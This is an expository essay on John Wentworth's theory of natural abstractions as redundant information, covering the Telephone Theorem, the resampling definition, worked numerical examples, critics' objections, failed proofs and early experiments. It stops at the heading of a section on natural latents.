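# Wentworth's account of natural abstractions as redundant information

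## Background: natural abstractions and the Telephone Theorem

In February 2022 John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), argued that good concepts summarise information found in many parts of the world at once. His first example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* was the pencil. A person can learn from almost any pencil that pencils usually have a graphite core inside wood, and can then predict the materials in almost any other pencil.

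The proposal was part of Wentworth's larger project on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world has high-level summaries of this kind and that humans and AI systems tend to converge on them. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear, for instance, contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the gearbox's behaviour requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that a wide variety of learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries.

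Wentworth's interest in natural abstractions comes from alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the states of quantum fields, so any precise statement of human values needs the high-level objects as its inputs. If AI systems form the same concepts, researchers have some hope of specifying those inputs and finding them inside a neural network. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he noted that a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, although by his rough count there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Babies must therefore start with some sense of which groupings are worth naming. This is good evidence that humans share such a sense, but much weaker evidence about non-human minds.

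### Information, independence and blankets

The 2022 proposal grew out of an earlier result, the Telephone Theorem, about information that travels a long way. The theorem uses some terms from probability theory.

The mutual information of two variables, I(X; Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, measured in bits. Suppose a speaker whispers either "dish" or "fish", with equal probability. A listener with perfect hearing gains one bit. A listener who mishears one time in ten gains only about 0.53 bits, because when they hear "dish", there is still a 10% chance that the speaker whispered "fish".

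Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps predict the other. For example, two thermometers in the same kitchen rise and fall together, so each carries information about the other. But once the room's true temperature is known, one reading no longer helps predict the other, because the two instruments' errors are unrelated.

Wentworth represents the physical world as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Physical influence is local, so arrows join only variables that are close together. For example, no arrow runs from a hot toaster to a thermometer across the kitchen, because the toaster affects the thermometer only through the air between them. It warms the air touching it, which warms the air beyond, until the warmth reaches the thermometer.

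A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes everything on one side of it independent of everything on the other. It corresponds to a cut in the graph. The arrows that cross the cut are the only channels between the two sides, so their values carry all the information either side has about the other. A shell of air around the toaster is a Markov blanket. For a closed box, the blanket must include both the walls and the state of the contents at the moments when someone shuts the box and opens it again, because the contents can affect the outside only through these.

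### The theorem

A long sequence of blankets can be nested like spheres around the toaster, each cutting off all the earlier ones from the rest of the world. The variables in successive blankets are M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on. M_0 can influence M_2 only through M_1, and so on outwards, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The children's game of Telephone has the same structure, because players whisper a message down a line and each hears only the player before. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) works out in four steps what information can survive when the line is very long.

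1. I(M_0; M_{n+1}) ≤ I(M_0; M_n). Layer n+1 has no access to M_0 except through layer n, and no processing of M_n can add information about M_0. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information is never negative. A quantity that cannot rise and cannot fall below zero must converge, so I(M_0; M_n) approaches a limit, provided it was finite at the start. The limit may be zero.
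3. The loss in a single step is I(M_0; M_n | M_{n+1}): whatever M_n would still add about M_0 for someone who already knows M_{n+1}. Because the sequence converges, this loss shrinks towards zero.
4. Suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then P(M_0 | M_n) = P(M_0 | M_{n+1}) for every pair of values of M_n and M_{n+1} that can occur together. Write f_n(M_n) for the whole distribution P(M_0 | M_n). The condition becomes f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability 1.

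Wentworth calls the last equation a deterministic constraint. It accounts for all the information about M_0 that gets through, because f_n(M_n) contains all the information layer n has about M_0. Most real chains lose a little information at every step, so the equation holds only in the limit. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) gave the formal version, in which f_n(M_n) converges in probability to some limiting random variable.

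In a game of telephone, information about the original word is usually lost as players pass it on. If every player mishears one time in ten, the mutual information with the original word is 0.53 bits after one whisper, 0.32 after two, 0.08 after five and less than 0.01 after ten. Information about a message's length could last longer, but only if each player always passed on a message exactly as long as the one they heard. Wentworth's slogan in the September 2021 update to *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* was that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

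If a speaker can repeat a word when a listener asks, the speaker's memory has held the word all along. The word was therefore never lost, and a blanket at that later time has to include the speaker.

Wentworth's guiding physical example was a box of gas. Here the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, so "far away" means "much later". The molecules collide chaotically, and chaos quickly amplifies even quantum-sized uncertainty until the early positions and velocities don't help predict the later ones. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which stay the same from one snapshot to the next, remain useful for long-term prediction. Physicists describe a gas by just these quantities, or by the equivalent trio of temperature, density and pressure. The example depends on the uncertainty, because in a perfectly deterministic and reversible gas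 each exact snapshot would fix all the earlier ones and no information would be lost.

### Survival without exact agreement

Wentworth's slogan is too strong if it means that two layers must at some point agree exactly. In his counterexample, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original piece, then throws the original away. The length of each new piece has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The person then cuts two copies of each new piece, discards the old ones, and repeats the process, so layer n contains 2^n pieces.

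The useful quantity is the average length in each layer. To get from one layer's average to the next, add the average of 2^n fresh errors, which has variance σ²/2^n. The total error variance of the average at layer n, measured against the original string, is therefore

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^n) = σ²(1 − 2^(−n)).

With σ equal to 1 mm, the numbers run as follows.

| Layer | Pieces | Typical error of the average | Typical change from the previous layer's average |
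|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 mm | 0.71 mm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 mm | 0.50 mm |
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 mm | 0.18 mm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.9995 mm | 0.03 mm |

However long the copying goes on, the average is as informative as one measurement of the original string with an error of 1 mm. If the original length was uncertain by a standard deviation of 10 mm before any measurement, the first layer carries about 3.8 bits of information about it, and the amount then levels off at about 3.3 bits. In a single line of copies, where each piece is copied only once, the error variance grows by σ² at every step, so the line carries 0.5 bits after a hundred copies and less than 0.01 after ten thousand.

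With probability one, the averages of two successive layers never agree exactly, but they get closer and closer, which is enough to preserve the information. Wentworth called this "the big loophole" and noted that it matters mainly when many channels carry copies of the same information. He suspected that every approximate constraint of this kind comes from an average over independent errors, but had no proof. The example also points towards the 2022 proposal, since the information survives through redundancy.

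### Objections to the theorem

Leon Lang, who co-wrote the 2023 review, complained in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics was close to a tautology. His self-described "uncharitable" reading reduces it to two statements. The first is that to predict M_0 from M_n, it is enough to keep the distribution P(M_0 | M_n). The second is that these distributions grow closer together along the chain, because a chain cannot lose information forever. The first is true almost by definition, and the second restates the fact that a decreasing quantity with a lower bound converges. Lang added, however, that he had not found the proof trivial.

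This seems right as a description of the formal result. The function f_n in the proof is the distribution P(M_0 | M_n), and nobody could learn from the theorem that energy is the quantity to measure in a gas. Wentworth wanted something like energy or an average length, which can stand in for the full distribution and is easier to find. He was hopeful because finding functions that agree between neighbouring layers means solving equations, which is hard but much more tractable than integrating over huge numbers of variables to work out long-range distributions directly. So the theorem does suggest where to look. Lang replied that he had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system.

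Lang also questioned the direction of the result. The theorem concerns the information that distant layers carry about a fixed M_0, so f_n summarises the distant layer. A concept such as "gear" should instead summarise the nearby object, keeping only the details needed to predict distant things. Although mutual information is symmetric, a summary of M_n for predicting M_0 is not necessarily a summary of M_0 for predicting M_n. In the string example, the limiting average equals the original length plus an error, so the original string alone does not determine it.

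The first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that far-away information is low-dimensional, but Chan and colleagues pointed out that the theorems do not show this. For example, if every layer copies the whole message without error, all the conditions of the theorem hold, yet the "summary" is as large as the message. Real systems lose nearly all information over long distances because of noise and chaos in this universe, and the evidence for this has to come from observation.

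The same review objected to the infinite limit. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy. Taken literally, the theorem would discard the rotation speed along with the jitter of single atoms. Most useful concepts seem to belong to middle distances, where only some information has faded, and the theorem gives no way to choose the right distance.

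### The choice of blankets

In 2022, Wentworth set out to fix another defect in the theorem. It starts from a particular sequence of blankets, and a different sequence may give a different summary. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, illustrated the problem to him with a house that has two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Blankets that follow the first beam outwards preserve the episode, those that follow the second preserve the heart rates, and in most other directions neither signal survives. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions depend on the direction in which one draws the blankets.

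The house ends up with a separate summary for each way of moving away from it, which is awkward because natural abstractions are supposed to be features of the world that don't depend on who draws the diagram. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth replaced the layers with a procedure that repeatedly discards one variable and resamples it given the others. He claimed that the information that survives gives a single summary, valid for every sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets.

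## Redundant information defined by resampling

Almost any small patch of metal in a spinning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning. Averaging the velocities of the atoms in one patch cancels their random jitter and leaves the motion the patch shares with the rest of the gear. Someone who loses the data for one patch can therefore recover its rotation from the other patches, but not the jitter of its atoms, because distant patches contain no information about it.

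*Abstractions as Redundant Information* turns this observation into a procedure.

1. Start with variables X_1 to X_n, a joint probability distribution over them, and one set of values drawn from that distribution. Call these starting values X^0.
2. Pick a variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat this for a very long time. Call the values after t steps X^t, and the values after arbitrarily many steps X^∞.
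4. Ask what X^∞ still reveals about X^0.

The redundant information is whatever information about X^0 remains in X^∞, and its amount is the mutual information I(X^0; X^∞). In the gear example, each redrawn patch gets fresh jitter, but its average motion matches that of the other patches. After every patch has been redrawn many times, none of the original jitter is left, but the gear is still turning at its original speed.

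Wentworth's patches contain only about a hundred atoms, too few for a single patch to give an accurate estimate of the gear's velocity. At room temperature an iron atom's velocity in any one direction varies by about 200 metres per second, so the average over a hundred atoms is still uncertain by about 20 metres per second, which is faster than the rims of many gears move. A patch of a million atoms, about 25 nanometres across, reduces the error to 0.2 metres per second. The procedure works even with the smaller patches, because each redraw uses all the other patches together.

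His other example is a collection of human genomes. If one is discarded and resampled from the rest, the new genome matches them at the many places where they all agree. At a place where 10% of them have a particular mutation, the new genome gets it with a probability of about 10%. Repeated resampling soon erases whether a given person had the mutation, but with enough genomes its frequency in the population changes very slowly.

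The conserved information, F, is a summary of the starting values that contains everything the procedure preserves. Formally, P(X^∞ | X^0) = P(X^∞ | F(X^0)). Chan and colleagues pointed out that F can be the whole distribution P(X^∞ | X^0), so F exists whenever X^∞ is well defined. But this F may not be small or easy to compute. The definition also doesn't specify how to divide F into separate quantities. A gear's temperature is as redundant as its rotation speed, for example, but F could just as well be divided into their sum and their difference.

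### Gibbs sampling

Statisticians use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. They start from arbitrary values, redraw one variable at a time (usually in a fixed order), and wait until the values no longer depend on the starting point. Wentworth studies the information that is slow to disappear, which is a nuisance to statisticians because it prolongs the wait.

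Resampling can take a very long time to erase some of the information in a magnet. In a standard model of magnetism, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. If a block of these atoms is cold and most point up, an atom redrawn given its neighbours will nearly always point up, so a single atom's deviation disappears almost at once. The whole block reverses only if a region of "down" atoms spreads right across it. The typical wait for this grows at least exponentially with the block's width, so the block's overall direction is highly redundant.

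However, the block does reverse eventually. If every combination of values has positive probability, resampling a finite system eventually erases all information about its starting point, so I(X^0; X^∞) is zero. Under a literal reading of the definition, most real objects would therefore contain no redundant information. Wentworth instead considers infinitely large systems, where erasing that information can take forever.

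### A coin and its record

Small systems can preserve information forever only if they contain perfect copies. Suppose X_1 is the result of a fair coin toss and X_2 is a written record of it. If the record is always right, either value can be discarded and redrawn without loss because the other determines what the new value must be, so the one bit survives any number of redraws.

Now suppose that the record is wrong 10% of the time. Each redraw matches the value it is based on with probability 0.9, which multiplies the correlation with the original value by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the coin and the record are redrawn alternately, the correlation falls to 0.11 after ten redraws and to about 2 × 10^−10 after 100. The losses are the same as in the earlier game of telephone, with each redraw corresponding to one player.

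Wentworth concluded that two variables preserve for ever only what they agree on exactly, as with the constraints in the Telephone Theorem.

### A stick measured many times

With many variables, information can last a long time without any exact copies. Suppose n people each measure a stick of length ℓ, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The variables are ℓ and the n measurements. One sweep of the procedure redraws all the measurements given ℓ, then redraws ℓ given the measurements.

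The average of the new measurements differs from the old ℓ by about σ/√n, and the new ℓ differs from that average by about the same amount. So ℓ takes a random walk, and after T sweeps it has typically moved by about σ√(2T/n). With 100 measurements, ℓ typically moves by about 1.4σ in 100 sweeps.

Wentworth's calculation stops there, because he assumed that nothing was known about ℓ beforehand. To count bits, suppose that ℓ has a normal prior distribution with standard deviation τ. The best estimate of ℓ then shrinks the average measurement towards the prior mean by a factor of 1/(1 + σ²/(nτ²)). Each sweep multiplies the correlation with the original length by this factor, so the correlation between the first and last values of ℓ after T sweeps is

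ρ = (1 + σ²/(nτ²))^(−T).

Two normal variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information. If τ is ten times σ, the final length carries the following amounts about the original length.

| Measurements (n) | 100 sweeps | 10,000 sweeps | 1,000,000 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.83 bits | 0.105 bits | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 6.14 bits | 2.83 bits | 0.105 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 9.47 bits | 6.14 bits | 2.83 bits |

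The table shows why the order of limits matters. If the number of sweeps goes to infinity first, no information about the original length remains, however many measurements there are. If the number of measurements goes to infinity first, ℓ never changes, so the final values determine the original length exactly, and an exact real number contains infinitely many bits. If both go to infinity together, the amount of information left depends on their ratio. It is 2.83 bits if the two numbers are always equal, and other ratios can give any other positive amount.

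Wentworth knew about this problem and wrote that he would handle it "mainly by ignoring" it, hoping a mathematician would tidy up later. A year later, Chan and colleagues reported that none had, and that it was still unclear in what sense the process converges to an X^∞.

Leon Lang raised a related worry in a comment on the 2022 post. If the system is infinite from the start, the redundant information will often be infinite too, and he asked why we should then expect a small summary F. The stick example is a partial answer. Its infinitely many bits all specify one number, the length, so infinite information can have a one-dimensional summary. But the example was built around one length, and Lang was right that Wentworth had not shown that realistic systems have such a summary.

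In practice, Wentworth looks for information that is lost slowly. This seems the most sensible reading of the definition, since it also works for finite systems. With 100 measurements, the errors in the original measurements disappear after one sweep, while the length lasts for about 10,000 sweeps. Distinguishing the two doesn't require an infinite limit, but it does require choosing how slow the loss must be. A later construction, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), avoids the long run of resampling by redrawing all the variables once, simultaneously.

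### Information stored in only a few places

Resampling one variable at a time counts information as redundant even if only two variables carry it. If every variable in a system had an exact duplicate, the procedure could use the duplicate to restore any variable it discarded, so everything would count as redundant, including pure noise. Many parts of real systems come close to this. For example, neighbouring atoms have tightly linked positions, but the details they share don't matter to anyone far away.

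Wentworth instead resamples small groups of variables together. Suppose 50 variables each have one duplicate, making 100 in all, and each step resamples a random pair. Each step has a 1 in 4,950 chance of resampling a given variable together with its duplicate, so their shared value lasts about 5,000 steps on average before disappearing. In general, resampling m variables at a time eventually erases any information stored in m or fewer variables.

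The choice of group size m matters more when information exists in few copies. The gear's rotation speed is present in billions of patches and the linked jitter in only a few, so groups of ten and groups of a thousand give the same result. But a family recipe might exist in only six copies, so the choice of m determines whether it counts as redundant. Wentworth's preferred version avoids choosing a number by allowing groups of any finite size in an infinite system. Erik Jenner, a co-author of the 2023 review, replied that the theory should also handle finite systems.

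Group resampling also handles variables that predict one another only in combination. Suppose three variables record the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of the variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Redrawing one variable at a time therefore preserves both bits of information indefinitely, while repeatedly redrawing two at a time destroys them.

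Partial information decomposition, an existing framework, treats such cases differently. It divides the information that several source variables carry about a separate target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, where "synergistic" means available only from the sources in combination. Resampling involves no target. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that the framework did not suit his purposes because it deals with small systems, where he doubts that any definition of redundancy has the properties he wants.

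### The choice of variables

A more serious difficulty is that redundancy depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Chan and colleagues gave the example of two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it, so each particle's position carries information about the other's. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those terms the redundancy can disappear.

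Suppose the two positions are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) = 0.737 bits, and after one redraw of each position, the pair still carries 0.737 bits about its starting values. The sum and difference of the positions describe the same pair equally well, but they are independent, so redrawing each of them once erases all information about the starting values.

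The same thing can happen with many variables. If the variables are 100 measurements of the stick, without ℓ itself, redrawing individual measurements preserves information about the length for thousands of sweeps. If the variables instead describe the same data by the average measurement and each measurement's deviation from it, the procedure loses all information about the stick's length the first time it discards the average, because the deviations carry no information about the average.

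Wentworth replied that physics provides the right variables. Influence is local, so the natural way to divide the world is into small regions of space and time. A variable that mixes the states of five distant regions makes little sense, and no animal would sense the world that way. People can use different coordinates to describe the inside of a region, but resampling the whole region gives the same result in any of them.

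Jenner was not convinced, because describing particles by their centre of mass and each one's displacement from it seemed perfectly reasonable to him, even though it mixes all the particles. He also noted that a series of local changes of variables, each affecting a small neighbourhood, can together mix a great many variables if the neighbourhoods overlap. So allowing only local changes is not enough unless there is also some limit on how they combine.

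Wentworth's reply works well for the gear, since patches of metal are regions of space and it is hard to think of a better way to divide a gear. It works less well for pencils. Lang, who credited the thought to Jenner, noted that if each X_i is a pencil, each variable is already a high-level object, so someone must have picked out the pencils before the procedure could begin. If the variables were instead fixed regions of a room, pencils would move in and out of them, and it is unclear what resampling would preserve.

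### The observer's probabilities

Lang also asked what it means to resample part of the physical world. As he understood the procedure, an observer forgets the data for one patch, uses their knowledge of physics and the other patches to predict it, and samples from the prediction. He argued that there is probably no real randomness in the universe, so the probabilities must belong to the observer. But then different observers could find different information redundant, and the abstractions would not be natural.

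Whether two genomes share redundant information depends on the observer's probabilities. To a geneticist who already knows exactly how common every mutation is, the genomes of two unrelated people are independent draws from a known distribution, and neither carries any information about the other. The genomes are redundant only to someone still unsure of the frequencies, because each genome then helps to estimate them. Similarly, the graphite in pencils counts as zero bits of redundant information for anyone already certain that all pencils contain it.

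A commenter asked Wentworth about blobs of random noise, which seem to form a natural category although the particles in one blob reveal nothing about those in another. Wentworth replied that if the blobs share an unknown mean and standard deviation, these are the abstract information. He said that completely independent blobs do not form a natural abstraction, at least in terms of mutual information. He expected the theory would eventually have to go beyond mutual information, especially for mathematical concepts such as groups.

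Elsewhere in the same discussion, Wentworth described his setting as a "God's eye" model. He wants to work out the abstractions within one given model of the world before asking what an agent inside that world could learn. This setup assumes that everyone has the same probabilities but does not explain where they come from.

In a 2024 conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, suggested that the pressure of a gas is a useful concept only to someone who cares about large-scale patterns, not to someone who cares about the position of one particular particle. Wentworth replied that, because of chaos, even the second person could not predict where the particle will be much later any better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow. On this view, an observer's goals do not change which summary is best, but at most make part of it unnecessary.

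But Wentworth accepted that the summary depends on what an observer can detect, and he agreed with Soto that an observer with different senses might have different natural abstractions. He expects the differences to shrink among generally intelligent agents, because an agent that pursues many goals has reason to learn many abstractions and to pick up new ones when it needs them. Humans cannot see infrared light, for example, but they have built cameras that detect it. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument.

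Wentworth (2025) argued in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that the same few quantities are the right summary of a gas for a human, a superintelligence or an alien, provided the observer has at least some uncertainty about the molecules. A rough calculation for ordinary air supports this. Each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's path by roughly 100, and a molecule collides about seven times per nanosecond. An observer whose measurements are a billion times more precise than a human's can therefore follow the molecules for only four or five more collisions, which take less than a nanosecond. On any longer timescale, the two observers are left with the same summary. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for pencils, where observers might also differ in what they already know.

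## Does redundant information explain what distant parts share?

Wentworth's main claim about redundant information is that it accounts for everything distant parts of a system share. For example, someone who already knows how fast a gear is turning should learn nothing about the jitter on one side from the jitter on the other. In symbols, if B_1, B_2, ... are nested blankets with no variables in common, then I(B_1; B_n | F) approaches zero as n grows.

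The argument in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has four premises.

1. If information travels far, each blanket it crosses is enough on its own to compute it.
2. If two separate blankets each determine some quantity, resampling any one variable leaves that quantity unchanged.
3. F therefore contains all the information that travels far, whichever blankets someone chooses.
4. Given F, the remaining interactions are still local, so each blanket still separates its inside from its outside.

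The conclusion follows from applying the Telephone Theorem again to whatever remains uncertain once F is known. By premise 4, the blankets still form a chain. Any information that passed through the whole chain would have to be determined by each blanket, but F already contains all such information, so nothing more can pass through.

### What resampling preserves

Premise 2 holds when the blankets agree exactly. A single variable belongs to at most one of the two blankets, so when it is redrawn, the other blanket still fixes the quantity, and the new value must be consistent with that quantity. The blankets must not overlap, because a variable that belonged to every blanket would carry its value across all of them, yet the first redraw would erase that value. The premise also holds for finite groups of variables, because information that crosses infinitely many separate blankets exists in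 infinitely many copies, and no finite group contains them all.

In Filan's example of the house with two antennas, F contains both the television episode and the heart rates, because each beam contains many copies of its own signal. A single summary now works in every direction, but it has to be big enough to include the information needed for each one.

Premise 1 is less secure, because real layers rarely agree exactly. With the copied strings in *The Telephone Theorem*, the averages of successive layers only get closer and closer. A signal travelling outwards crosses each gap between layers once, and its total losses can never exceed the information it started with. But resampling crosses the same gaps repeatedly and can lose a little information each time, as it did with the coin and its imperfect record. Even if the coin and record disagreed only one time in a million, 0.013 bits would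 remain after a million redraws.

Adding layers slows the loss, and an infinite number can prevent it. The strings retain the value that the averages approach. Redrawing any finite number of strings affects only finitely many layers, so it does not change this limit. As in the stick example, the result depends on letting the system become infinite first. Chan and colleagues restated this part of the argument in *Natural Abstractions*, but they did not formalise it and were not sure that anyone could prove it.

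### The failed proof of locality

Wentworth called premise 4 the factorization theorem. A distribution factors over a graph if it is a product of terms that each involve only a small cluster of neighbouring variables. According to the theorem, if the original distribution factors over a graph, the distribution of X^∞ given X^0 factors over the same graph. In the gear, each patch's vibrations would still directly affect only the adjacent patches, even for someone who knows the overall rotation. Wentworth valued this result for its own sake, because locality lets people study one part of the world without keeping track of everything else.

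Wentworth's proof sketch combines three facts. First, after enough resampling, a further redraw no longer changes the distribution of X^∞ given X^0. Second, each redraw depends only on the variable's neighbours. Third, the current values contain everything about the starting values that could affect the next redraw. So, given X^0, each variable in X^∞ depends on the rest only through its neighbours. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem is then supposed to turn this into a factorization.

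In March 2023, Chan and colleagues reported that Wentworth had told them the proof was incorrect and the theorem might be wrong. They did not say which step was faulty, but the last one is a good candidate. It relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which normally requires every combination of values to have positive probability, but a finite system can preserve information forever only if some combinations are impossible.

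Losing this premise matters because the other three imply only that F contains the right summary for each sequence of blankets. F also contains other information, and conditioning on it can make independent variables dependent. For example, two fair coin tosses are independent, but once you know whether they match, you can work out one from the other.

Resampling can have the same effect in a system with purely local interactions. An example is a ring of six beads, each red, green or blue, in which neighbours always have different colours and all 66 permitted colourings are equally likely. Suppose beads 1 and 4 are both red. They form a blanket between beads 2 and 3 on one side and beads 5 and 6 on the other. Going round the ring, each pair is either green then blue or blue then green, and neither pair helps predict the other.

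Resampling redraws one bead at a time. If both pairs run green then blue, every bead has two neighbours of different colours, so it can only be redrawn in its current colour and the ring never changes. Six of the 66 colourings are stuck in this way. The other 60 can all eventually be reached from one another by resampling, so for those F records only that the ring isn't stuck. Knowing this is still enough to make the pairs dependent. If the ring isn't stuck and beads 1 and 4 are red, the two pairs must run in opposite orders, so we can work out one from the other.

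The factorization theorem is therefore false for this ring. It also fails for an infinite collection of separate rings, so assuming an infinite system is not enough to make the theorem true.

### Independence without the locality premise

The ring is a counterexample only if resampling redraws a few beads at a time. Wentworth preferred to allow groups of any finite size in an infinite system. Some of those groups would include the whole ring, so redrawing them would erase the record of whether it was stuck. In this version, distant parts become independent given F, where F is everything that no such redraw can change, and the proof doesn't need premise 4. Let A be any part of the system with a finite amount of information, and let R_n be all the variables after the first n.

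1. Redrawing the first n variables never changes F, so R_n must determine F.
2. It follows that I(A; R_n | F) = I(A; R_n) − I(A; F).
3. As n grows, I(A; R_n) falls towards the information about A that is present in every R_n, however large n is. Redrawing a finite group cannot change that information, so it is part of F, and the difference in step 2 approaches zero.

The extra information in F is harmless here because distant variables contain all of it. In the ring, by contrast, a few beads on the far side don't reveal whether the ring is stuck. However, the proof doesn't establish how far apart two parts have to be, and it doesn't apply to finite systems.

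In May 2023, Wentworth found an exact result for a finite number of steps. The procedure runs for T steps, each of which redraws some variables that are not neighbours of one another. Influence spreads by at most one link per step, so parts of X^T at least 2T links apart depend on separate random draws and are exactly independent given X^0.

But X^0 is as large as the system, and the required distance grows with each step. One commenter objected that the theorem only lets people ignore information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that resampling also discards much of X^0, and that the next task was to find a small summary of the rest.

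### The 80% doubt

The faulty proof also undermined a more ambitious claim Wentworth hoped to show, that the low-level variables follow an exponential family given F. In an exponential family, a few totals can summarise any amount of data. For a normal distribution, for example, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares contain everything a sample reveals about the mean and variance. Wentworth called the exponential-family form the maxent form because maximising entropy (choosing the most spread-out distribution with given averages) produces it.

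The maxent form would have made abstractions much easier to calculate. In the 2022 post, Wentworth estimated that the computation would grow roughly with the cube of the number of variables, which was still too slow for the large models he most wanted to test.

Wentworth planned to use his generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It applies to systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others, given some parameters. If a low-dimensional summary of the variables contains everything they reveal about those parameters, then most of the variables must follow an exponential family. To substitute F for the parameters, he needed F to be low-dimensional and each variable to still interact with only a few others given F. The factorization theorem was supposed to guarantee the second condition.

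In late 2022, Wentworth announced in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that he had a satisfying proof of the maxent form. By March 2023, he had told Chan and colleagues that this proof was wrong too, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the maxent claim itself was false. He gave no such estimate for the factorization theorem.

### The size of F

The first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Towards the end of the 2022 post, Wentworth called this "basically proven", provided that his proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical. He acknowledged that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension.

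Chan and colleagues objected that the claim is about dimension, so a proof that doesn't address dimension can't settle it. None of the theorems limits the size of F or shows that a small F exists. Wentworth conceded in a comment on the review that he had been overexcited and claimed too much. He had assumed that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional in practice, as energy and volume are in physics, but now thought this was arguably not true in general.

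Genomes show how much information exact copying can preserve. Nearly every cell in a human body has the same sequence of about three billion DNA letters, or about six billion bits. That is tiny compared with a full description of the body's roughly 10^27 atoms, but the small size is a fact about biology, and the theorems would still hold if cells copied far more.

Even a small F could be unusable. Chan and colleagues gave the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Scrambling F preserves all its information, so mutual information is the same for the useful version and the useless one. Two minds could have the same information about the world and still have no feasible way to translate between their concepts. This matters for alignment because researchers hope to recognise human concepts inside AI systems. Wentworth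 agreed and replied that he had spent most of the past month working on how abstractions are represented.

### Middle distances

The infinite limit causes trouble even for abstractions that are small and easy to use. Chan and colleagues' objection about the gear, whose speed matters nearby but not in another galaxy, applies here too. It also applies to time, since nobody at the heat death of the universe could recover the gear's speed. Wentworth completely agreed that the theory had to work at finite distances, and said this had been a major focus of his work for a couple of months.

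A simple calculation shows what the limit leaves out. Suppose each layer in a chain passes on two independent bits, miscopying the first with a probability of 10% and the second with 0.01%.

| Layers crossed | Information left about the first bit | Information left about the second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.999 bits |
| 10 | 0.008 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.92 bits |
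| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.56 bits |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.013 bits |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At infinite distance both bits are gone, so the limit doesn't distinguish between them. Between about 20 and a few hundred layers, however, the second bit is clearly the right summary, and the exact distance hardly matters because the two error rates are so far apart. If a system had bits with every error rate in between, the right summary would change slightly with each distance. Chan and colleagues asked whether real abstractions come in clearly separate levels or shade into one another, a question that can't be answered with theorems about infinite limits.

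Wentworth also used the finite case to defend his informal style. He saw little point in writing rigorous proofs about infinite systems when the final theory would have to handle finite approximations, and he didn't yet know the best way to do that. Jenner sympathised, but expected most of the work to be turning the ideas into substantial results about finite systems. Wentworth admitted that this had already been harder than he expected. In his later theory, set out in *Natural Latents*, the guarantees still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

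Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics, was harsher and called Wentworth's technical ideas oversold and underwhelming. On natural abstractions, he complained that a version of the independence theorem without a graph implied nothing interesting about finite systems, and that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumed a small summary existed, which was what most needed explaining. He did not doubt that the independence theorem was true, and he thought a finite version might well be possible.

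### The early experiments

Wentworth has always seen the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and he developed the theory partly to make tests possible. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but reported in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that this "basically didn't happen".

Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The attempts basically failed. Wentworth didn't explain why, but the game is deterministic, and the 2022 post had listed deterministic computation among the loopholes still to close. He also tried to find "local" abstractions, a term he did not define, in an image-generating neural network, and reported that this worked quite well.

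Wentworth had not written up either experiment, so readers cannot tell what he measured or what would have counted as failure. This makes the image result weak evidence. In his reply to the review, he mentioned simple checks from the summer of 2022 on networks trained on handwritten digits. Those checks concerned information at a distance, so they did not test the resampling definition.

Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched an experiment to test whether the definition captures human concepts. Researchers would train a model to predict each pixel of a handwritten digit from all the others, then use it to redraw an image one pixel at a time. If the definition does capture human concepts, a six should still be a six after many redraws, and might also keep some of its original handwriting style. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the wrong probabilities.

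## Natural latents: redundancy joined to mediation

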